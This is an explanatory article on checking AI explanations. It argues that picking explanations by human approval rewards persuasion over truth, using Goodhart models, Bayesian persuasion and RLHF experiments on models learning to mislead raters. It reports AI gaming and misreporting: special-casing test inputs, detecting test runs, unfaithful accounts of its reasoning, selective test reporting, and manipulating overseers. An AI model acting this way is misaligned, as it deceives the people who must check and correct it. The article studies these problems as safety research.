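# Checking an AI's explanations without rewarding it for persuasion

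## What does it mean to check an AI's explanations while it works?

Online checkability is the ability of programmers to check what an AI is doing, and why, while it is still working on a task. The term comes from AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed it in the mid-2010s among the problems of building an AI that carries out limited tasks under human direction. Programmers cannot follow every step of a fast and complicated system, so much of the checking has to rely on the AI's own explanations. If the AI picks whichever explanation its programmers will rate highest, it is choosing explanations for their effect on the programmers, and a persuasive falsehood can earn as high a rating as a clear truth.

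### An AI that takes orders

Yudkowsky set out the problem on Arbital, a wiki-style website. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that follows a series of human orders. An AGI is an AI that can learn new fields about as widely as a human can. Each order is limited in scope, so a finite effort completes it and further effort adds nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. The standard example in Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, by Yudkowsky (2016), is an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink and do only that. The AI should not paint everything else in case some of it counts as a car, or build painting machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is painted.

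A task-directed AGI is "online" in the sense that it can ask its user questions before and during a task. In a comment under the *Task-directed AGI* page, Yudkowsky describes how work with an "online genie" would go. The humans give it a short-term objective. The genie describes its plan and the probable consequences, and acts only after the humans have checked them. The humans then look at the results and make their next request.

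The AI's own questions can't catch every problem because, as Arbital notes, the AI must first recognize that a situation is ambiguous. If it confidently misreads an order, it won't ask about it, so the user also needs a way to question the AI. Yudkowsky's *Safe plan identification and verification* makes this part of the goal. The AI should be able to tell which outcomes would fulfil the task and find an acceptable plan for reaching one of them, and the user should be able to verify through further questions that the plan is acceptable. An AI with an excellent plan can still fail the last requirement if the user can't tell the plan from a bad one.

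The *Task-directed AGI* page ends with a short list of further problems. It includes "Online checkability", followed by the problem of explaining things to programmers "without putting the programmers inside an argmax" for how well the AI is "explaining" (the quotation marks around the last word are Arbital's). Arbital's *List* of value-alignment subjects includes the same two problems in the same order, but calls the second "Reporting without programmer maximization". Neither list explains these entries. *the tree of ai alignment on arbital*, a compilation of one-line summaries of the site's pages, includes no page on either subject, and Yudkowsky does not seem to have written one. This section's account of the two problems is therefore partly a reconstruction.

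An argmax is the option that gives the highest value of a score. If three candidate explanations would score 6, 9 and 7, the maximum is 9 and the argmax is the second explanation. In symbols, an AI that takes an argmax over a set *E* of possible explanations outputs

*e*\* = argmax over *e* in *E* of *S*(*e*),

where *S* is the score. The programmers are inside the argmax when *S*(*e*) depends on how they react to *e*, for instance when it is the rating that they would give. Yudkowsky, in *User maximization*, warns in general terms that whoever tells an AI to optimize such a quantity has told it to optimize the user.

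### A test suite that passes

Suppose a billing program miscalculates payment due dates around 29 February. Several tests fail in its test suite, a collection of short checks that each run the code on a fixed input and compare the output with the right answer. A programmer asks an AI to fix the bug. The AI changes the code and reports that the suite now passes because the change corrects the leap-year rule.

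The AI may have corrected the rule, or it may have added code that recognizes the dates in the tests and returns the expected answers. In the second case, the tests pass but customers still get wrong bills. The programmer must decide from the explanation whether to accept the change.

Programmers who audit AI-written code already look for the second case. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, has a checklist of its forms: expected values copied into the code, chains of conditions that match only the tests' inputs, and code that looks for signs that a test is running. The recommended way to check for special-cased inputs is to change the input slightly. If the tests use 29 February 2028, the programmer can try 29 February 2032.

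The test suite may also be weak, especially when an AI wrote it. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, had agents write tests and then ran those tests on deliberately broken code. In one task, the whole body of a mail-handling function was replaced with a line that returns zero. GPT-5.4's test still passed, so a report that "the tests pass" would have been true of the broken function as well as the working one. The test covered only already-seen messages, for which the function is supposed to do nothing. The reference tests used cases with visible effects, such as an unread message that the function should mark as read.

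### How ratings get into the objective

The explainer in this example, the AI or the part of it that produces the explanation, would today be a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text. Developers train its behaviour rather than writing it by hand. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that people specify an objective and a search procedure adjusts a neural network until it does well by that objective. In reinforcement learning, the objective is a reward, a number that the system receives for what it does. The system makes many attempts, and training shifts it towards the kinds of attempt that received higher rewards. Karpathy says this works best on tasks with a verifiable result, where the system can start afresh, try many times and get a score for each attempt.

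A test suite is a convenient source of such scores because it can run thousands of times without a human present, but it rewards the special-cased dates as much as the corrected rule. No test suite exists for explanations, so developers rely on human judgment. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes this approach as asking humans during training which behaviours are safe and useful. Usually, people rate or compare outputs and the ratings become the reward, often through a second model that learns to predict them. An approval score is a score of this kind that records how good the listener, the person an explanation is meant for, judges the explanation to be. Training on approval scores pushes the system towards the highest-rated output, though it is not guaranteed to get there. The paper adds that the approach can fail when a task is too complicated for a human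 to judge directly.

*Open subproblems* gives a small example of how a rating can fit more than one goal. One user holds up strawberries and other objects in front of an AI's camera, and a second user presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The concepts "strawberries" and "events that make the second user press the button" both fit all the data, but the users meant only the first. One commenter on Arbital recounts a physical case that he had heard from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her team had trained a robot to recognize success at putting a block into a slot, and then to bring about whatever it would recognize as success. The robot placed the block where it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot, though it was far away. As he remembered it, the team solved the problem by also giving the system the positions of the robot's joints. This is a second-hand anecdote about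 a simple machine, and the repair was easy because an independent measurement was available. The altered date gives the programmer with the billing program an independent check too, but for many explanations nobody has found an equivalent.

### Truth, reasons and understanding

The programmer may want to know three things, and an explanation can succeed on one while it fails on another.

She may want to know whether the claim is true, and it matters which claim she checks. She can run the test suite to confirm that it passes, but it would pass whether the AI fixed the bug or found a way around the tests. She needs to know whether the change corrects the leap-year rule for every date, including dates that no test covers.

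She may also want to know whether the message gives the AI's real reasons. Researchers on explainable AI commonly call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg set out this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They point to systems in which a separate component learns to write explanations from human-written examples. Its explanations will tend to sound right, but nothing ties them to the model's decision. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats plausibility as another word for persuasiveness, which an explanation can have whether or not the model was correct.

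An explanation can be true about the code without being faithful to the AI's reasons, and vice versa. Suppose the AI tried forty changes more or less at random, kept one that made the tests pass, and then wrote an account of diagnosing the leap-year rule. If the change happens to be right, the claim about the code is true but the account of the AI's reasons is false. If the AI instead misread the billing rules, changed the code to match its misreading, and accurately reported its reasoning, the explanation is faithful but the code is wrong. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models in general can give a wrong answer together with a faithful account of how they reached it.

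An AI's reasons matter even when its code works, because they affect how much a programmer trusts it with the next task. A programmer who believes that the AI diagnoses bugs will give it harder ones and check its work less closely. If the AI actually tries changes until the tests pass, it will eventually find one that recognizes the tests and passes them without fixing the bug.

Herrewijnen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that language models explain their own outputs faithfully. The model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how that process ran. Asking for an explanation can change the decision. Models also tend to flatter users and make things up, so a coherent rationale may have little to do with what caused the answer. This is an opinion paper, and it doesn't establish how often explanations are unfaithful, which is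 hard to measure. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the lack of any true explanation to compare against. Researchers use indirect measures instead, but according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. The auditing rules in *TestJack* treat an agent's own words only as supporting evidence, even when the agent all but admits that it is just trying to make the test pass.

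Finally, she may want to know whether she has understood the explanation. It can be true and faithful and still be too hard for her to follow, and she may not notice. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which convinces a layperson but which a doctor can see is flawed. Feeling that she has understood is therefore weak evidence that she has, though an approval score may record only that feeling. Asking her what the new code returns for 29 February 2032 would be a better test.

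Drawing on research into how people explain things to one another, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish several uses of explanation. These include examination, where the listener checks that the explainer is right, and justification or persuasion. The programmer is conducting an examination, while an AI that chooses its words by approval score is like someone offering a justification, so the same message has to serve both purposes.

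Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people treat an AI's explanation as an argument to weigh rather than as testimony about the AI's reasoning. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions are in slight tension, but the programmer can use both. She can decide whether to accept this change by testing the message's argument against the code, wherever the argument came from. But she needs to know whether the message describes what the AI actually did to decide how far to trust the AI with the next change.

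### What a useful check has to do

The surest check would be to fix the bug herself and compare the two fixes. But she gave the task to the AI to save that time, and if she repeats all the work, she has no use for the explanation. On harder tasks, she may also lack the skill. Repeating the work also wouldn't tell her how the AI arrived at its change. She can still do part of the work by reading the changed lines, trying a few dates, and asking why the change touches a file that has nothing to do with leap years. The explanation is useful if it directs this limited effort to the places where a mistake or a trick would show.

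A check also has to come out differently in the two cases. Before she reads the message, suppose she puts the odds at 9 to 1 that the AI really fixed the bug. After reading it and finding it convincing, her odds should be

9 × (chance of a message this convincing if the fix is real) ÷ (chance of a message this convincing if the code recognizes the tests).

If the AI can write an equally convincing message whether or not the fix is real, the fraction is 1 and she has learned nothing, even if she feels reassured. If a real fix is five times as likely as a false one to produce such a message, the odds that the fix is real rise to 45 to 1, or about 98 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that a convincing message is evidence only to the extent that it is harder to be that convincing about a false claim.

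When the check has to happen depends on whether the AI's action can be reversed. A change to a program can wait for approval, and the programmer can reverse it afterwards. Some other tasks have effects that can't be reversed, so the check has to come before the AI acts, while the user can still refuse.

All this takes human time. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and co-author of the debate paper, argued in the comments on the *Task-directed AGI* page that involving a human in every medium- or long-term decision will rapidly become impractical. He proposed a "pseudo-genie" that consults the human only occasionally and otherwise predicts what she would have said. If the original genie was safe and the predictions are good, the pseudo-genie should be about as safe. Yudkowsky (2015) accepted this with reservations, one of which was that the change must not introduce new ways of maximizing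 the operator.

He also had reservations about what counts as a good prediction. Suppose an AI must predict what a human will say about the contents of ten barrels that only the human can look into. The first nine hold red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The AI reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth, but its balls are white. The human finds the error glaring, though nothing in the earlier answers pointed to it. Christiano thought such errors would mostly be harmless so long as people behave responsibly, and the two did not settle the matter. In the billing example, the tenth barrel might be a contract under which one customer's payments fall due by a different calendar. The programmer knows about the contract, but no test or past rating reflects it. She will catch the mistake only if the explanation tells her enough about the new rule to see that it does not fit that customer.

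## Why does choosing the best-rated explanation favour persuasion over truth?

In user maximization, an AI optimizes a quantity that includes the user's reaction. Yudkowsky's own example concerns instructions rather than explanations. An AI chooses its policy by maximizing the probability that it carries out its user's instructions. The user will give more instructions later, and what she asks for depends partly on what the AI does and tells her. If the formula treats her instructions as a variable, the AI can raise the probability by getting her to ask for easier things. Holding them constant prevents this, so the AI can raise the probability only by doing the work better.

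User maximization is a special case of a wider problem. In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky argues that if achieving any of an AGI's goals involves its programmers or users, the AGI has an incentive by default to optimize those people too. For instance, an AGI with the goal of improving itself has a reason to keep its programmers from interfering. Influencing people is a means to another goal in that example, whereas an approval score rewards it more directly because the score measures the listener's reaction.

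That reaction depends on more than whether the explanation is true. The programmer with the billing bug may rate a message higher because it sounds confident, or because it blames the leap-year rule she already suspected. If the AI can find features like these and nothing stops it from using them, a hard search for the highest rating will turn up explanations that have many of them.

An AI can learn to please raters without understanding their psychology or wanting to deceive them. Training on ratings reinforces any turn of phrase that pleased the raters, even for no good reason. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* compares such an AI to a genie that finds the loopholes in a wish without being evil. The genie only looks for very high scores, which are unusually likely to be wrong.

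A sceptic can agree with all this and still doubt that ordinary writing has features that would lead a careful programmer to accept a false claim. Experiments can test whether such features exist, and arithmetic can help estimate how much they would matter if they do.

### What the winning score is made of

Write the score of an explanation as

*S* = *T* + *B*,

where *T* is the part that it earns by being true and *B* the part that it earns by persuasion alone. Measure both from the average candidate, so that each has a mean of 0. Suppose that *T* and *B* are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Persuasive features then move ratings twice as much as truth does. The ratio is invented, but the method works for any other.

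The programmer sees only *S*. The best guess at *T* gives truth its share of the variance:

E[*T* given *S*] = Var(*T*) ÷ (Var(*T*) + Var(*B*)) × *S* = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) × *S* = *S*/5.

This follows because the covariance of *T* − *S*/5 with *S* is 1 − 5/5 = 0. For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so *T* − *S*/5 has a mean of 0 whatever the score.

Suppose the AI writes 1,000 candidates and sends the one with the highest score. The standard deviation of *S* is √5, or about 2.24, and the highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 7.2, with about 1.4 coming from truth and 5.8 from persuasion. If the AI could have chosen by *T* alone, the winner's *T* would have been about 3.2.

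The programmer still gains from the selection, because a candidate picked at random has an expected *T* of 0. A wider search helps further. With a million candidates, the winner's score is about 10.9 and its expected *T* is about 2.2, but *B* rises to 8.7. If she reads the score as a measure of truth, she overestimates the winner more when the AI has searched harder. A winner with a score of 7.2 also has about a one in twenty chance of being less accurate than the average candidate.

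This is a form of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Arbital gives an example closer to the billing program, in which IBM once paid programmers per line of code and so gave them a reason to write more lines whether or not the software needed them. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several ways this can happen. They call the *T* + *B* pattern "regressional", and they hold that no choice of measure avoids it, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its errors.

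The errors may also be larger for some candidates than for others. In an example from Arbital, five actions are each worth $10, and estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five other actions would each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average, but someone who takes the action with the highest estimate will take a losing one about nine times in ten. Errors in rating explanations can vary in the same way. A programmer can rate a three-line message fairly accurately by comparing it with the code, but she can badly overrate a long account that rests on ideas she doesn't know. An AI that sends whatever scores highest will tend to send long accounts of this kind, even if she underrates them as often as she overrates them.

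### When a harder search stops helping

The steady rise in *T* depends on the normal distribution, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) shows. Extreme values of a normal variable become rare very quickly. Of the draws that are at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 percent reach five. A huge score is therefore very unlikely to come from persuasion alone, and most likely comes from both parts together. A heavy-tailed distribution has many more extreme values. If the chance that *B* exceeds *x* falls as 1/*x*³, then 97 percent of the draws that pass 100 also pass 101. Slightly more extreme persuasion is then almost as common, and a huge score nearly always comes from a huge *B*.

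The effect on truth can be worked out for this case. Keep *T* as before, and let the density of *B* fall as 1/*B*⁴, which matches the 1/*x*³ tail. An explanation with score *S* and truth *t* must have *B* = *S* − *t*. Relative to *B* = *S*, the density there is (1 − *t*/*S*)⁻⁴, or about 1 + 4*t*/*S* when *S* is large. Averaging *t* with these weights gives

E[*T* given *S*] ≈ 4/*S*.

The expected *T* is about 0.2 at a score of 20 and 0.04 at a score of 100. In the normal model, it would be 4 at a score of 20. A little selection still helps, but as the search widens, *T* falls back towards the average for an unselected explanation. Thomas and Kwa call this catastrophic Goodhart.

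Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general version. If *T* and *B* are independent, *B* has a heavy tail and *T* has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected *T* returns to its average as the required score rises. If instead the tail of *B* is light enough and *T* has no upper limit, the expected *T* grows without limit. They also prove that heavy-tailed errors can defeat the penalty developers commonly use to keep a model close to its starting point, because a model can get a very high average score from rare, extreme errors while hardly changing.

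Nobody knows whether persuasion has a heavy or a light tail. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which learn to predict human ratings. They examined the scores these models gave to tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts, and searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. One set of results was ambiguous, but overall the scores looked light-tailed, and the search found only small gains. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but they were small even for 2024, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. The experiment also measured whole scores rather than errors, and involved no human listeners.

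Even light-tailed errors can do damage if *T* and *B* are not independent. A true account of the billing fix might have to admit that the AI tried forty changes and doesn't know why one of them worked. A false account can be short and certain. Let *ρ* be the correlation between *T* and *B*, with the same standard deviations as before and both parts still jointly normal. The formula becomes

E[*T* given *S*] = (1 + 2*ρ*) ÷ (5 + 4*ρ*) × *S*.

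When *ρ* is 0, the expected *T* is *S*/5 again. When *ρ* is −0.5, it is 0, so choosing the best-rated explanation is no better for truth than choosing at random. When *ρ* is −0.75, it is −*S*/4. The best of 1,000 candidates then scores about 4.6 and has an expected *T* of about −1.1, so the programmer would be better off with an explanation chosen at random.

*T* can stall even when it has no overall correlation with the score's error. Kwa and colleagues imagine a score that measures very good and very bad answers perfectly but is noisy for those in the middle, where *T* lies between −1 and 1. The top scores then go almost entirely to middling answers that were overrated by chance. Under strong selection, the expected *T* tends to 1, because the highest scores come from the top of the middling range. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but their point stands, since past a certain level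 more selection brings no more truth.

A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post thought that even this kind of model understated the problem. An expert may judge ordinary proposals well, but her opinion would no longer be a reliable guide to the truth if a proposal contained superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer did not expect such errors to look anything like independent noise. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the general pattern with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Nobody could detect this fault from readings taken in ordinary weather. Similarly, a programmer's good record of judging colleagues' explanations is weak evidence of how well she will judge one that an AI selected from a million for its effect on her.

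### Persuasion without a lie

In the *T* + *B* model, persuasion works through the listener's mistakes. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows that an explainer can benefit from persuading even a listener who makes no mistakes, without lying.

Their example is a trial. A judge cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

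With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is 30/60, or exactly 0.5, and she convicts. (The model breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, but a very slightly more accurate investigation would remove the tie and still lead to almost as many convictions.) She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that only 30 percent are guilty.

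Each of her decisions is rational. She acquits the 40 defendants whom the investigation clears, and they are certainly innocent. Yet she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, so the investigation has benefited only the prosecutor.

An AI that reports on its own code could be in the prosecutor's position. Suppose the programmer puts the probability of a real fix at 0.3 and will accept the change if that probability reaches 0.5. The AI reports every test result honestly, but it chooses which tests to run, and it picks tests that a real fix always passes and that special-cased code passes 3 times in 7. A report that everything passed is then 7/3 times as likely if the fix is real, which raises her odds from 3:7 to 1:1, and she accepts. She will accept 60 percent of such changes, and half of those she accepts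 will be bad. If she had started at 9:1 in favour of the fix, she would have accepted it without evidence, and the AI would have had nothing to gain by running tests.

The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision has a threshold. Bayes' rule requires the judge's beliefs after the investigation to average to her starting belief: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the prosecutor's reward rose in proportion to the judge's belief in guilt, no choice of investigation could raise that reward on average. A decision to accept or reject also has a threshold, so the AI gains by bringing as many cases as possible just over it. An approval score that only recorded a rational listener's probability would not reward this, but a real listener's rating also includes the *B* of the earlier model.

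The model makes the strong assumption that the prosecutor settles on an investigation in advance and can't hide the result. An AI might instead run many tests and mention only the ones that passed. A rational listener who knew this would discount the report, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the explainer can't gain more in any other communication game than in theirs. The 60 percent is therefore a ceiling, but only for a listener who understands the situation. The discussion in the forum post *bayesian persuasion*, where an economist applies the model to persuasive AI, points out that in most cases nobody could define the full set of possible states of the world. For example, a programmer who has never heard of code that detects when it is being tested can't allow for that possibility.

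She may also have good reason to rely on the AI. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will usually benefit from trusting what an AI tells them, so it is a mistake to picture AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch. They still have to notice the part that is off. Similarly, the judge gives the evidence the weight it deserves, yet half the people she convicts are innocent.

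### Philosophers as raters

Choosing explanations by rating is most worrying when the listener can check them only against her own judgment. Suppose a developer wants an AI to get better at philosophy. The developer has it write arguments on topics such as what people owe to future generations, asks professional philosophers to grade them, and trains the AI on the grades. No test or experiment will later show which arguments were right, so the grades measure only the philosophers' approval, and training pushes the AI towards arguments that convince philosophers.

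A human-written argument that convinces philosophers is more likely to be correct than one that doesn't. Experts rely on this when they change their minds, and much intellectual progress depends on their willingness to take a strange but convincing idea seriously. But they developed their judgment on arguments by other people, who couldn't try a million versions on them first. If experts came to believe that an AI could convince them of either side, they would have to stop treating its arguments as evidence, including the good ones. Mistakes would also be hard to notice. A society could act on a mistaken moral theory for a very long time without any result that proved it wrong, whereas a bad economic policy tends to show in its results and a government can reverse it.

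The developer could train only on arguments that a computer can check as proofs, but few philosophical questions reduce to proofs. Or it could penalize the AI whenever philosophers approve of an argument that someone can prove wrong. This works against *B* directly, but it requires a supply of provable errors, and the AI might learn to avoid misleading people only on questions where a proof is possible.

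Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, is more hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, he argues that people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Many readers can tell that Derek Parfit, one of the leading moral philosophers of the last century, did very good work, though they couldn't have done it themselves. Philosophers could therefore grade AIs somewhat better at philosophy than themselves, those AIs could grade the next generation, and so on up an "escalating ladder". The graders would mark the quality of the reasoning rather than agreement with their own views. They could also train several different AIs and trust conclusions more when the AIs converged on them. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, but accepts that this method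 might fail. For instance, an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian could reason equally well and never agree.

The ladder depends on graders who can tell sound reasoning from an excellent imitation of it. Readers who recognize Parfit's skill still disagree about whether his conclusions are true, so they are judging something that is only partly *T*. Each new generation of AIs would also be selected for whatever its graders overrated. Convergence among the AIs would help if their errors were independent, but AIs that learned from the same philosophers might converge on those philosophers' weaknesses.

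Another plan, which Bentham's Bulldog credits to the researcher Carl Shulman and finds more promising, relies less on raters. The developer would train several AIs to reason by different rules, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition. It would then test them on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and forecasting, and ask the most accurate AI the philosophical questions. This selects an AI for being right rather than for winning raters' approval. However, the AI that does best on checkable questions may not do best on uncheckable ones. Good forecasting may require little more than simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may also require the right intuitions to start from.

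### Where the argument fails

The best-rated explanation can also be the most truthful one, most simply when the AI and the listener share interests. A prosecutor who wanted only correct verdicts would choose the investigation that always reveals the truth, and the judge would be right every time. Bringing interests closer without making them identical is less reliable, since Kamenica and Gentzkow find that making the two sides' preferences more aligned can reduce how much they communicate. Training on approval does not by itself give an AI the listener's interests, because it rewards the AI for getting her approval.

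The argument is also weaker if the programmer can easily check most of what an explanation says, because persuasion then affects her rating less. If the standard deviation of *B* falls from 2 to 0.5, truth accounts for four fifths of the variance in the score instead of one fifth. The best-rated of 1,000 candidates then has an expected *T* of about 2.9, up from 1.4 and close to the 3.2 that a perfect measure would give. Formal proofs come near this ideal, since a computer can check them however they were found. Thomas and Kwa apply the same test to having AIs write alignment research for people to rate. They say this will be useful if judging proposals is substantially easier than producing good ones, and they identify whether it is easier as a crux between the alignment researcher John Wentworth on one side and Paul Christiano and Jan Leike on the other.

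Finally, truths may be easier to argue for than falsehoods, which makes *ρ* positive in the formula. At *ρ* = 0.5, the winner of 1,000 has an expected *T* of about 2.5, even though persuasion still counts for more than truth in its score. Proposals to have AIs argue against each other rely on truth having this kind of advantage. The billing example shows how much the advantage can vary within a single message. If the AI really corrected the leap-year rule, it can invite the programmer to try any date she likes, a test that special-cased code would fail. She can't test its account of how it found the fix this way, and a tidy false story of diagnosis may be easier to defend than the truth that it made forty guesses.

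## Do AI explanations mislead people in experiments?

If truths are easier to argue for than falsehoods, people should accept true explanations more often than false ones. Several groups of researchers have tested this, but what their results mean depends on how they used the AI. Training a model on approval scores tests the selection argument directly. Prompting a model to be convincing shows how persuasive it can be on request, but not whether training on ratings would make it persuasive. Some researchers only asked for an explanation, which shows how far people are swayed when nobody is trying to persuade them.

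### Training on ratings

The most direct test is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training on human ratings through a reward model. Earlier researchers had mostly induced misleading behaviour on purpose. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would produce it unintentionally.

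In a reading task, a small language model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. One version was trained with a reward model that imitated human judgments of such arguments. Another was trained with a reward model built from data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two chatbots.

In a programming task, a second small model wrote Python programs. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they first watched how people checked code. Because people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, of which there were 34 on average.

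Thirty-five readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, then judged answers the model gave before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes to check each one and the option to run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and nobody told them which version of the model they were judging.

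| Task and source of reward | Approval of all outputs | Mistaken judgments | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved in any of the three settings. The judges were making an effort, since the readers used their full three minutes and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Before training, such an argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other.

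The last column shows how little approval was worth as evidence. Even if the students had approved every correct program, their approval would have multiplied the odds that a program was correct by only 1 ÷ 0.296, or 3.4, before training. After training, the multiplier would have been 1 ÷ 0.479, or 2.1. (Wen and colleagues measured these rates on problems that both versions got wrong.)

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. The students had to rely more on their own three to five tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests and the untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent, but the student's tests caught only the untrained model's mistake.

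Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### A reward model without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code for the reading task cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. The language model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have rewarded it for doing so. When they reran the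 training, each model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

They then repaired the Chatbot Arena version by giving both models the full passage, switching to a newer language model, and having it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing passages can't fully explain the original pattern, and the older model or its prompts must have mattered too. The researchers had too little computing time to find out which. They did not repeat the human judgments or rerun the other two settings.

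Chandna and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in the programming task. The code cut off roughly 30 percent of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They would still be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect there. They also accept the general argument that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on their users' feedback.

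A forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's side. They say that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software, and that leaving out the passage was meant to imitate hurried raters who can't check a long source. They also defend the experiment as a "model organism", a system that researchers build to study a failure. That is a weaker claim than the original one, that the behaviour emerges naturally from standard practice.

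The readers had the passage in front of them and still approved many more wrong answers after training. The critique leaves that result intact but undermines the inference that ordinary training would have the same effect. In the *T* + *B* model, the reward in the reading task could hardly depend on *T*, so training could only select for *B*. An AI that can't find the truth learns to sound right if its rater can't check its answers. When the AI was given the passage, much the same kind of training made its answers more accurate.

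Later evidence on RLHF supports Wen and colleagues' findings, but less directly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent. In the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. The Marketplace results measure the model's wording, so they don't show how many people would have come to believe something false.

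### Explanations on request

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a short list of facts about a person and had it predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. It was correct about two thirds of the time for students and nearly three quarters of the time for adults' earnings. Each of 320 online participants made 20 of these judgments with the AI's prediction in view. A quarter of them saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers varied the explanations only by changing the prompt, without training the model.

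The researchers had expected people's accuracy to fall as explanations became more persuasive, but they found no significant difference. Calibration, the match between people's confidence and their accuracy, did not noticeably change either. Reliance, the share of predictions that people followed, was significantly higher with a neutral explanation than with none. Somewhat persuasive explanations increased it slightly less, and that increase was not quite significant. Extremely persuasive ones increased it even less, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. A plain request for an explanation therefore increased reliance at least as much as a request to persuade.

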